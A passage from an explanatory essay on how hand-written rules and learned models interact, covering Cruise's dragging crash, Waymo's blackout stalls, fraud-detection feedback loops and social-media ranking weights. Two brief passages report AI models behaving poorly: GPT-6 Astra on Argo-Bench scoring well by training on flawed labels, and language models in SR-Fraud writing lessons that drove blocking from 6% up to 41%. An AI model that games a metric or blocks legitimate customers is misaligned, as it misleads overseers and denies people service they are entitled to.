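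That estimate helps explain why road testing had not revealed the problem. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total, and at the estimated rates, the chance of meeting the problem at least once in that distance is between about 5% and 39%. Cruise used simulation and old driving data to produce the estimate in the three weeks after the crash. Simulation could have revealed the problem sooner, but only if someone had thought of the scenario. Koopman notes that even after the crash, Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" about tracking a pedestrian through such a sequence.

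Cruise's remedy was an update to the collision-detection software. The company reported that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on October 2. Cruise did not explain in the filing whether the update located impacts more accurately or made the rule more cautious when the location was uncertain. It installed the update in its supervised test cars. By then, California had suspended the company's driverless permit, accusing it of failing to disclose the dragging. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, closed its investigation with an *ODI Resume* (2025), which records that Cruise had ceased operating.

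Koopman recommends a broader change, which is to make a car wait briefly for remote staff after it detects a collision before it moves again. Cruise's staff connected to the car within about five seconds, but it was already pulling over. In Tempe, action suppression delayed hard braking, but Cruise's car had no similar delay before it could drive away from a collision. Koopman suspects that public anger at stalled robotaxis pushed the designers towards clearing the road quickly. This conjecture is plausible because, according to the recall report, the post-collision manoeuvre was meant to minimise "safety risks and other disruption".

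### The blackout

Waymo's cars failed in the opposite way two years later, by waiting for remote staff and blocking the road. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a car may also request a "confirmation check" from a remote employee before it crosses. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer.

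Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city supervisors' hearing in March 2026. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. That is about one long stop for every four or five of the 7,000 dark signals crossed, which makes that total less reassuring, although some of the stops may have happened elsewhere. Someone had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA). In the others, the car eventually drove on.

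At least three of the stopped cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff trying to get cars moved called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. The surge in requests from the cars had left them waiting for help and, according to Waymo, had also slowed the hotline.

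### A queue calculation

An illustrative calculation shows how a rule that is safe for one car can block a fleet. All its numbers are invented except the fleet size of 800. Suppose 20 remote assistants are on duty and each request takes one of them two minutes, so together they can answer 10 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car drives for two hours between requests, so the fleet sends between six and seven a minute and an assistant is nearly always free.

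In a blackout, each car needs an answer after every 30 minutes of driving. With all 800 cars moving, the fleet would send almost 27 requests a minute, and a queue would form. It stops growing eventually, because a car that is standing still sends no new requests. The balance comes when the moving cars send exactly as many requests as the assistants can answer:

moving cars ÷ 30 minutes = 10 requests a minute, so 300 cars are moving

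The other 500 are stopped. Since the assistants release 10 cars a minute, each stop lasts 500 ÷ 10 = 50 minutes.

| Situation | Cars | Driving time between requests | Cars stopped at any moment | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 800 | 2 hours | 13 | 2 minutes |
| Blackout | 100 | 30 minutes | 6 | 2 minutes |
| Blackout | 400 | 30 minutes | 100 | 10 minutes |
| Blackout | 800 | 30 minutes | 500 | 50 minutes |

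With 100 cars, the blackout is barely noticeable. Above about 320, each extra car lengthens the queue without increasing the number of cars moving. The company could clear the jam by putting at least 50 assistants on duty instead of 20, or by changing the rule so that cars needed an answer only once every 90 minutes. A test of one car at one dark signal would show a two-minute wait regardless of fleet size, so only a fleet-scale test could reveal the problem.

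Waymo's history fits this pattern. The company introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment and found that they worked during smaller outages. It is now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but at the hearing it declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars. The calculation also leaves out some features of the real jam. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to release particular cars first. He also speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made delays grow beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

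Waymo does not disclose which component decides that a car needs a check. It could be a hand-written condition or a learned model's low confidence. If it was a learned model, the requests would naturally have arrived at the same time, because hundreds of cars running the same model were encountering the same unfamiliar scene. If it was a hand-written condition, the blackout is a case of one rule overwhelming the people who answer the requests, and is weaker evidence about learned models.

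### The fix and the regulators

Waymo can now tell the whole fleet that a regional outage is under way. Cars that meet dark signals then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo product director told the hearing, as Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This reduces the number of requests instead of adding staff, but it also removes a safety check when many signals are dark. The effect on safety depends on how often remote staff would have overruled the car, and Waymo's account of the blackout includes no figure for this.

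At a CPUC conference in January 2026, Waymo declined to tell state regulators how many cars had stalled or to give a timeline of events, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). A judge reprimanded the company for withholding the number of stoppages, and it later reported 1,593.

In July 2026, San Francisco's mayor called for statewide standards for emergencies and major events after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In August, the CPUC allowed Waymo to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*, 2026).

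### How cautious should a fallback be?

For a single car, the case for caution is strong, because a wrong guess at a dark junction can kill someone, while an unnecessary wait usually lasts a few minutes. Stopping is also one of the few responses that can help when the software has misunderstood the situation, as in the Cruise crash, when a slipping wheel made the car stop. Waymo told the March hearing that its cars in San Francisco had 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers did. This is Waymo's own comparison, and it covers everything the cars do, so it does not show how much the fallbacks contribute. It also counts only crashes, so it omits the kind of harm that the blackout caused, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late.

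Critics argue that companies count a stop as safe too readily. Smith wants the industry to set a minimum standard for what qualifies as a minimal risk condition. He argues that a car that pauses in a lane of moving traffic in a way that a human driver would not may not deserve to be classed as able to drive without a person ready to take over. Koopman told Fortune that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. It replied at the hearing that it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

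Koopman's distinction between management and software is hard to maintain here, because the rule in the cars determined how many staff Waymo needed, and that number was different in a blackout than on an ordinary day.

The blackout does little to weaken his advice that cars should wait for a person after a collision. Collisions are rare and seldom involve many cars in a fleet at once, so the requests would be unlikely to form a long queue. NHTSA found only five collisions with pedestrians in the 2,759 reports it examined from Cruise. By contrast, one failed substation can darken hundreds of traffic signals within minutes.

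An earthquake would be even harder to handle because it could knock out the mobile network as well as the traffic signals. Smith points out that without wireless communications, the cars could not receive remote assistance. They might not receive Waymo's message about the outage either, and each car would then have to decide by itself whether to cross an intersection.

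## Payment fraud: rules that hide the outcomes a model needs to learn from

A mistaken rule in a payment system is much harder to notice than a robotaxi that stops in the wrong place, because once the rule declines a payment, nobody learns whether the payment was fraudulent.

Aparício, Barata and colleagues at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, describe the usual design of such systems in *ARMS* (2020). A learned model first gives each payment a score, typically its estimated probability of being fraudulent. Hand-written rules then accept the payment, decline it, or alert an analyst to review it. A rule can use the model's score, other details such as the amount, or both. A payment may trigger rules with conflicting outcomes, so each rule has a priority, and the system applies the triggered rule with the highest priority.

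Rules are often meant to be temporary. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues at Booking.com, 2021) explains that investigators write a rule when they find a new kind of attack that the model misses, and the rule is meant to catch the attack until the model learns to detect it. But the model learns largely from chargebacks, in which a cardholder disputes a payment and the merchant or bank that accepted it has to return the money. Chargebacks take weeks or months to arrive, and a declined payment never leads to one. A rule that declines every payment in a new attack therefore prevents the chargebacks that would have given the model confirmed examples to learn from. This is the selective labels problem again, and what Sculley and colleagues call a direct feedback loop.

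### A worked example

Suppose a shop receives 1,000 payments for gift cards from new customers, and 100 of them are fraudulent. This group is unusually risky, since only about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent overall, according to Stripe's *How we built it*, an account of the payment company's fraud tools. A rule declines 120 of the shop's payments, including 90 fraudulent ones. The rule is useful because it stops 90% of the fraud, and three quarters of the payments it declines are fraudulent.

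The other 880 payments go through and 10 of them turn out to be fraudulent, a rate of 1.1%. The shop then retrains its model on the completed payments. These include very little gift-card fraud, so the new model rates the whole group as safe, including the kind of payment that the rule declines. An engineer reviewing the rule sees that it turns away 12% of customers in a group with 1.1% fraud. The rule looks redundant, so the engineer removes it. Fraud returns to 10%, and the model does not stop it. In practice, a model might detect some of this fraud using patterns learned from other products, so the damage could be smaller.

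The shop could instead count every declined payment as fraud, which would give 130 frauds in 1,000 payments, or 13%. That is closer to the true rate, but all of the error comes from counting 30 honest customers' declined payments as fraud. The retrained model would learn to treat similar customers as fraudsters.

A third option is to let through a random 5% of the 120 declined payments. On average, that releases six payments, of which 4.5 are fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 declined ones, so the shop multiplies 4.5 by 20 and estimates that 90 of the declined payments are fraudulent. Adding the 10 frauds that got past the rule gives the correct total of 100.

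| Treatment of declined payments | Payments counted | Frauds counted | Estimated fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 880 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Count them all as fraud | 1,000 | 130 | 13% |
| Release a random 5% and weight each by 20 | 1,000 on average | 100 on average | 10% on average |

### Counting every decline as fraud

*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes the second method as common practice and simulates its effects with more than 500,000 applications to open accounts at a large bank, about 1% of which were fraudulent. A model blocked suspicious applications, and the next model learned from the results, with every blocked application counted as fraud whether or not it was. The researchers repeated this over four steps, moving forward a month each time. They set each model's threshold so that it would appear to block 5% of legitimate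 applicants, a limit that banks usually require.

The researchers set the threshold using the same faulty labels, so the apparent rate stayed at 5%, and a bank in this position would see nothing wrong. Measured against the true labels, the rate was much higher and rose about threefold between the first step and the last.

A simple example shows why the error can grow so quickly. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent and 9,900 are legitimate. If a model blocks 5% of the legitimate applications and they are labelled as fraud, they add 495 false fraud labels to the 100 correct ones, so about five in six applications labelled as fraud are legitimate. If the next model repeats all of these mistakes and also blocks 5% of the remaining legitimate applicants, the true share of legitimate applicants blocked rises to 9.75%. After two more rounds, it reaches 14.3% and then 18.5%. Real models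 would not repeat every mistake, and in the simulation older data with correct labels diluted the false ones, but the growth has the same cause.

The errors also fell unevenly on older and younger applicants. Pombal and colleagues tried to correct this by setting a separate threshold for each age group to equalise the groups' false-positive rates, but the gap between the true rates still tended to widen as the false labels built up. Discarding older training data brought the apparent and true rates closer together but widened the gap between the age groups.

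It is a mistake to treat everyone a system let through as honest. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that gives AI agents data-analysis tasks in simulated companies, includes a delivery company whose couriers sometimes steal orders. A risk engine had warned 659 couriers in the first half of the year and deactivated 203 of them, of whom 199 were thieves. But 254 of the 456 it had not deactivated were thieves too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra trained a new classifier using the engine's decisions and staff-confirmed theft cases as labels. The classifier reached a high AUC of 0.932 on later data, but that test used the same kind of labels, so a classifier could score well by imitating the engine's decisions, including its failures to deactivate thieves. The task's longer prompt had recommended these labels, so the result is poor evidence of what GPT-6 Astra would have chosen by itself.

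### Releasing declined payments at random

Stripe encountered the problem when it retrained its fraud model. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, Manapat describes a model that did well in validation and then, in production, blocked payments with a score above 50. A year later, the company trained a new model in the same way on newer data, and it performed much worse in both validation and production. Manapat accepts that fraudsters change their behaviour, but blames the drop mainly on the first model's blocking, which had altered the data. The talk gives no figures and no experiment that separates the two causes.

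Stripe's solution was to let some of the payments it would have blocked go through at random. The simplest version releases 5% of them, as in the gift-card example. The general method is inverse-propensity weighting, where a payment's propensity is the probability that the system lets it through. If payment *i* has propensity *pᵢ*, and *yᵢ* is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise, then:

estimated number of frauds = sum of *yᵢ* / *pᵢ* over the payments that went through

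A fraudulent payment adds 1/*pᵢ* to this sum if it goes through, which happens with probability *pᵢ*, and otherwise adds nothing. Its average contribution is *pᵢ* × 1/*pᵢ* = 1, so on average the sum equals the true number of frauds. A payment that the system always accepts has a propensity of 1 and counts once. The company uses the same weights when it trains the next model.

The formula fails if a payment's propensity, its chance of being released, is zero. Manapat's version sets that chance according to the model's score. If a hand-written rule also declines payments and never releases any, the weights cannot recover the outcomes of those payments. A company that wants to check such a rule also has to let through some of the payments the rule would decline.

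If the company never releases payments it would otherwise block, it does not know what share of fraud it catches. In an example Manapat invented, 900,000 of a million payments score below 50, and 10,000 of those turn out to be fraudulent. The company releases 5,000 of the other 100,000 and finds 4,000 frauds, which suggests 80,000 frauds among all 100,000. It therefore catches an estimated 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. The company can also reuse the same data to see how any number of other thresholds or new models would have performed.

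But releases cost money, and the estimates are noisy. If the system releases each payment independently, the variance of the estimated number of frauds is the sum of (1 − *pᵢ*)/*pᵢ* over the fraudulent payments. In the gift-card example, each of the 90 declined frauds contributes 0.95/0.05 = 19, so the standard deviation is √(90 × 19) ≈ 41 frauds, or 4.1 percentage points on a true rate of 10%. About once in 100 attempts, the released payments would include no fraud, and the shop would estimate a rate of 1%.

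| Share of declines released | Extra frauds let through per 1,000 payments | Standard deviation of estimated fraud rate, 1,000 payments | The same, 100,000 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 9.4 points | 0.9 points |
| 5% | 4.5 | 4.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 18 | 1.9 points | 0.2 points |

On average, a 5% release raises the number of successful frauds from 10 to 14.5 and the number of honest customers served by 1.5. A large company can use a small release rate because it has enough payments to average out the noise. A small shop may have to choose between a low rate that leaves its estimate too noisy to use and a higher rate that causes losses it cannot afford.

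Manapat recommends spending the money on releasing the payments that provide the most information. A payment that scores 51 could easily be legitimate, while one that scores 100 almost certainly isn't, so the chance of release should fall as the score rises. But if the system releases one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each of them has a weight of 10,000. Stripe found that its estimates of the model's performance jumped when a single such payment entered or left its 90-day measurement window. The formula for the variance also assumes that payments are independent, but a fraudster may try the same card 10 times in a row, so Manapat suggests making one decision for the whole checkout session.

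Tax and colleagues mention the same trade-off between bias and noise, and warn that removing all the bias may make a model's predictions worse than before. Accepting a little bias could be better, but they describe choosing the right amount as an open problem. Insurers face a similar problem because they usually investigate only the most suspicious claims. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) argues that this can mislead a model about what fraud looks like, and recommends choosing claims to investigate at random, with a probability proportional to their predicted risk.

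### Guessing from similar payments

A company that does not want to deliberately let fraud through can try to use similar payments it allowed to infer what would have happened to the ones it blocked. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested this on data from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. In its system, a language model reads a payment and the customer's recent history and rates the risk from 1 to 5. The system blocks payments rated 4 or 5. Each week, a language model also proposes rules that would block some payments rated 3 or release some rated 4, and ordinary code tests the proposals against past outcomes before adopting any. These rules are therefore not strictly hand-written, although people wrote the tests.

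The system can learn about missed fraud from chargebacks, but a wrongly blocked payment leaves no such evidence. Tan and colleagues therefore use payments rated 3, which went through, as a stand-in for blocked payments rated 4. If nearly all the payments rated 3 with certain characteristics turned out to be legitimate, the system may release payments rated 4 with the same characteristics. This assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the higher rating adds little information about those payments.

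The researchers could check the assumption because their system only replayed old data. All 16,140 payments in the test had gone through, so the outcomes were available even for payments that the new system would have blocked. When they gave the system the true outcomes, it chose a similar but slightly narrower release rule and caught 15.0 percentage points more of the fraud than a conventional classifier that was not retrained. The assumption worked fairly well, since the gain with the assumed outcomes was still 12.3 points.

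This check does not cover the payments that Coinbase's existing systems had already blocked, because those never entered the test. A stand-in may be least reliable for these payments, since they presumably looked more suspicious.

The 12.3-point gain also overstates the new system's advantage, because the conventional classifier blocked fewer payments. When Tan and colleagues had it block the same number, 982, the advantage was 8.2 points. Against a classifier retrained every month, it was 3.7 points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to 10.4), so the test does not show that the new system catches more fraud than ordinary retraining would.

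The paper's method for retiring rules is a sensible response to the trap in the gift-card example. Once a rule blocks certain payments, the system no longer gets data on their outcomes, so recent evidence for the rule becomes scarce. SR-Fraud retires a rule only if recent evidence counts against it and it also fails the test on older data that it originally passed, so scarce evidence alone is not a reason to remove a rule.

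Tan and colleagues also had the language model write free-text lessons from similar evidence and read them the following week, with no tests in between. The share of payments blocked rose from 6.0% to 14.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 8.6% to 41.4% with GPT-5.4. One likely reason is that the evidence included confirmed cases of missed fraud but none of wrongly blocked customers, so most of the lessons encouraged blocking more payments.

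### Which rules can a company remove?

Fraud teams accumulate rules, and old ones can be expensive to run or send analysts too many alerts. Aparício and colleagues explain why checking each rule's record separately fails to identify the bad ones. Suppose a high-priority rule accepts all payments from trusted customers, and a low-priority rule declines large payments. Judged alone, the second rule looks terrible because it would decline many payments from trusted customers. In the real system, the first rule accepts those payments, so the second never applies to them. If someone removes the first rule, the second starts declining them, although nobody has changed it.

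A blacklist can make one rule depend on what another did earlier. One rule may add a card or email address to the blacklist when it detects fraud, and another may decline any later payment that uses it. If the first rule is turned off, the second will eventually have fewer entries to match. Testing the change on a single payment would not reveal this, because the effect appears only on later payments.

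ARMS, the system that Aparício and colleagues built, therefore evaluates whole sets of rules. It replays past payments with some rules turned off, tracks how the blacklists would have changed, and measures the final decisions. Since it can't try every combination, it uses search methods such as a genetic algorithm, which starts with random sets of rules and repeatedly keeps the best ones, combines them, and alters them. In a test on artificial data with 98 rules, turning off 45 of them raised the share of fraud caught from 13% to 53%, probably because some of those 45 had been accepting payments that other rules would have stopped.

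The researchers then tested ARMS on about six months of payments from two online merchants. The first had nearly 200 rules, and ARMS kept about half of them while catching at least 95% as much fraud as before. The second had between 77 and 90 rules during the period, and ARMS kept about 20% of them without declining or flagging a larger share of legitimate payments. For the second merchant, trying random sets of rules and keeping the best one worked about as well as the genetic algorithm, which suggests that many of the rules overlapped.

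Selective labels limited what the study could find. The first merchant had about 14 automatically declined payments for every confirmed fraud, so counting them all as fraud would have left 14 out of every 15 fraud labels unverified. The researchers excluded these payments when searching for better sets of rules and did not try to optimise the decline rules, because the data could not show whether a decline was correct. The result for this merchant therefore provides little evidence about how good its decline rules were. The second merchant had analysts review most of its declined payments, so ARMS could consider every rule. Such reviews provide labels without letting fraud through, but analysts have limited time and can be wrong.

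ARMS also ran only on past data, with the model's scores fixed. The study is strong evidence that rules interact, but it did not measure how removing rules would affect the next model, and it could not show how fraudsters would respond. Tax and colleagues note that fraudsters occasionally retry old attacks to see whether a system still catches them, so a rule that seems to do nothing may be the reason an attack stopped.

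### Pneumonia and asthma

A rule can also change outcomes without removing any from the data. In the 1990s, Cooper and colleagues compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one of these methods, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used this prediction to decide whom to admit, it might have sent home people who needed intensive care.

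The intensive-care rule was a medical practice, but it affected the training data in the same way as a rule in software. Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients. A model that treated asthma as protective therefore scored better on the test.

The most accurate models in the original study were neural networks, which achieved an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. The researchers decided not to use the networks on patients. They assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew ways to correct it, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. They chose logistic regression, in which they could change the weight for asthma by hand.

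Caruana and colleagues later returned to the study's data on 14,199 patients and fitted a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and for a few pairs of features. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression on these data, and people could inspect each curve. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original team had not noticed. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

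An expert can delete such a curve or redraw it. The data contain too few asthma patients who went without prompt treatment to determine the right replacement, so the expert has to choose a value, which puts a hand-written rule inside the learned model. The slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) recommend keeping a suspect feature during training and editing it afterwards. Leaving asthma out from the start could let related features, such as wheezing, absorb part of the pattern. Hospitals usually can't collect the missing data through random releases, since withholding intensive care from randomly chosen patients to improve a dataset would be unethical.

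The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the 2015 account implies. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) says the explanation came from doctors at a project meeting, who thought hospitals had probably admitted these patients immediately. They also suggested that people with asthma notice breathing problems sooner and seek help faster, which does not depend on any hospital rule. Neither account compares asthma patients who received intensive care with similar patients who did not, so it isn't clear how much of the pattern came from the hospitals' practice.

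### If the rule stays

A model trained on data that a rule has shaped can still be right. In the gift-card example, 1.1% is the correct fraud rate for payments that get past the rule, and those are the only payments the model will score if the shop keeps the rule. Zinkevich's advice to block known spammers before their mail reaches the model depends on the same reasoning. Caruana similarly argues that an insurer estimating how many pneumonia patients will die should treat asthma as lowering the risk, provided that hospitals continue to give patients with asthma the same care. A hospital deciding whom to admit should not, because its decision would change that care.

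This defence is sound only while the rule stays in place, and fraud rules change often. The second merchant in the ARMS study added 13 rules during the study period. Someone therefore has to record which rules were active when each model's training data were collected, and retrain or at least retest the model when one of those rules changes.

A shop cannot learn whether a rule is good just by keeping it in place. Suppose the gift-card fraudsters moved to another shop, and the rule now declined 120 honest customers instead of 90 fraudsters and 30 honest customers. The shop's records of completed payments would still contain 10 frauds among 880 payments.

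## Social media ranking: hand-set weights on learned predictions

A fraud rule stops a payment or lets it through. Most of the hand-written rules behind a social media feed instead move posts up or down a list. Learned models predict how likely a particular user is to like a post, reply to it, share it or report it, and people decide how much each reaction should count. A post's score is a weighted sum:

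score = *w₁p₁* + *w₂p₂* + … + *wₙpₙ*

Here *p* is the predicted probability of a reaction and *w* is the weight people have assigned to that reaction. X, formerly Twitter, publishes this formula for its default feed, For You (X, 2026). Other rules remove some posts (filters) and lower the scores of others (demotions), and the highest-scoring posts that remain appear first. Platforms typically also estimate whether a post is, for example, clickbait or from a fake account (*Recommended Selves*, 2026).

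*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) distinguishes the formula's predictions from its weights, which are the platform's judgement of how much each reaction is worth. Engineers can check a prediction against what users went on to do, but they can't check a weight that way because there is no record of how many likes a reply is worth.

### Two ways to reverse the order of two posts

Suppose a user's feed could start with a friend's holiday photo or a provocative claim about politics. The model gives the photo a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. It gives the claim a 6% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. A like has a weight of 0.5. The weight of a reply was 13.5 on Twitter in 2023 and 5 on X in August 2026.

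| | Reply weight 13.5 | Reply weight 5 | Reply weight 5, reply predictions doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.235 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Provocative claim | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The claim ranks first with the old weight, but cutting the weight to 5 puts the photo first. In the last column the weight is still 5, but engineers have found that the model predicts only half as many replies as users write. They correct this by doubling every reply probability, which puts the claim first again.

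The correction would pass tests of the model, because the predictions are better calibrated and the AUC for replies is unchanged. But it affects the ranking in the same way as raising the reply weight from 5 to 10, a change nobody decided to make. The team could cancel this effect by halving the reply weight. If the correction were larger for some posts than for others, no single weight would restore the old order.

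The old weight of 5, like the messaging service's cut-off of 0.9, may have worked only because of the model's error. If so, the team should halve it, unless they chose 5 after careful thought about what a reply is worth.

### Facebook's five points for a reaction

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions alongside the like: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. The following year it began to count each reaction as five likes when ranking posts, according to internal documents reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Facebook reasoned that a reaction showed the post had made a stronger impression, because choosing an emoji took an extra step (Nieman Lab, 2021).

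The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes an early warning from a staff member that the change could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", and that this might let in more spam and clickbait. A colleague answered, "It's possible." In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to an extract in Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a ‘Like’*. Nieman Lab describes managers' response to such concerns as mixed, and notes that Mark Zuckerberg had acknowledged that people could use reactions to show dislike. Facebook later cut the angry reaction's weight to zero.

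Some critics thought the newspaper had singled out anger unfairly. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that all five new reactions had received the same weight, and proposed a headline about unintended consequences. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" promoted posts far more overall.

That is true of the total, but a ranking compares individual posts. In a formula like the one above, a 4% chance of an angry reaction adds as much to a post's score as a 20% chance of a like. A post that angers people therefore gains a lot, even if such posts are rare across the site. Under Facebook's equal weights, anger also counted as a reason to promote a post. A more accurate model could have made matters worse by better predicting which posts would anger each user.

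The 2019 finding shows which posts drew anger, but not how many extra views the weight gave them. To measure that, Facebook would have had to compare feeds that used the same models but different weights. The coverage describes the weights simply as points per reaction, but according to *Ranking and content*, by Facebook's parent company Meta, the feed uses thousands of signals to predict what each user will find interesting. The points therefore very probably multiplied predictions and not just counts.

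### Demotions that stopped working

Facebook also used demotions to limit the spread of posts it considered harmful but did not delete. In October 2021 its engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Posts that outside fact-checkers had found dubious were getting more distribution instead of less, with views up by as much as 30% worldwide, according to an internal report described in The Verge's *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media*. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks and then returned repeatedly until they fixed the problem on March 11, 2022.

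The internal report called it a "massive ranking failure" that had exposed as much as half of all News Feed views to "integrity risks". That figure is the share of views the fault could have affected, not the share that were harmful. The 30% figure is the increase in views of posts that Facebook meant to suppress.

Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022) reports that the bug dated from 2019, but its effects went unnoticed until the 2021 surge. Meta's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said only that the company had traced the cause to "a software bug" and fixed it. Without more detail, nobody outside the company can tell whether the bug involved a learned model. It may have been an ordinary mistake in the code that applied the demotions.

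Even an ordinary mistake of this kind would be hard to trace. Suppose a demotion halves the score of the provocative claim in the example, from 0.13 to 0.065. If the demotion fails, the score returns to 0.13, which is normal for a post. The model's predictions are still accurate, the feed still loads, and users may even react more. A rise in views of misinformation could also come from a big news event or a new hoax. An intermittent fault is even harder to trace, because engineers who change something just before the surge fades may think they fixed the fault.

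### Twitter's rules in 2023

Twitter published much of its ranking code in March 2023. Its main ranking model took several thousand hand-designed inputs, known as features, that described the user, the author, the tweet and past engagement, and it predicted the probability of each reaction. The 2025 version of the code still had features for an author's verification status and a post's predicted topic, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026).

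Twitter's release left out important parameters and the data, but a documentation file contained weights. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, from Landian News, lists updated weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 12 for a visit to the author's profile that Twitter counted as good, and 13.5 for a reply. In this list a reply is worth 13.5 retweets or 27 likes, so either Twitter had halved the reply weight or someone had confused likes with retweets.

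Several rules that ran after the model limited how many tweets from one author could appear, balanced accounts the user followed with other accounts, and suppressed tweets similar to ones the user had reacted to badly, according to Kuber Studio's *X Algorithm System Diagram*. The code also boosted tweets from people who paid for a Twitter Blue subscription. The NYU center repeated the researcher Jonathan Stray's suggestion that US regulators might require Twitter to label such tweets as advertisements if the boost counted as paid promotion.

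The most notorious lines of code in the release concerned particular people and political groups. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, says that earlier versions revealed preferences for Elon Musk's posts and measurements that favoured Republicans. The NYU center describes code, since removed, that counted how often Twitter served tweets from certain groups. Counting tweets does not itself promote them, but a company that tracks a group's reach may adjust other rules until that reach matches what it wants.

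### What X removed in 2026

In January 2026 X released the code for a new system built around a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models. PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* (2026) described it as a replacement for manual rules. X says in its documentation that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", and that the model learns what is relevant from each user's history of likes, replies and shares.

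The claim covers only features, which are inputs to the model, and not the weights applied to its outputs. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found a weighted sum of 22 actions, tuned by engineers, in the code released in May 2026. X published the values of the weights in August, and Antipov (2026) lists many of them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like").

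| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Some users concluded that one report cancelled 468 likes, because the weight on reports (234) is 468 times the size of the weight on likes (0.5). The next day, X added a note to the code explaining that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of reactions. The average predicted probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so X needed a large weight for reports to have any influence. At those rates, reports lower an average score by less than half as much as likes raise it.

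X therefore chose the weight of −234 with the model's typical predictions in mind. If a new model predicted twice as many reports, the same weight would lower scores by twice as much. X has removed the hand-written inputs, but the weights still depend on how the model behaves.

The weights are also easy to misread when several change together. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports that X raised the penalty for "not interested" from 43.2 in August to 55.72 by early December. Over the same period, the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty therefore fell relative to a like, from 86 times its weight to 79 times. But it rose relative to copying a link, from 2.2 times its weight to 2.8 times, because that weight was 20 on both dates.

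### The rules after the sum

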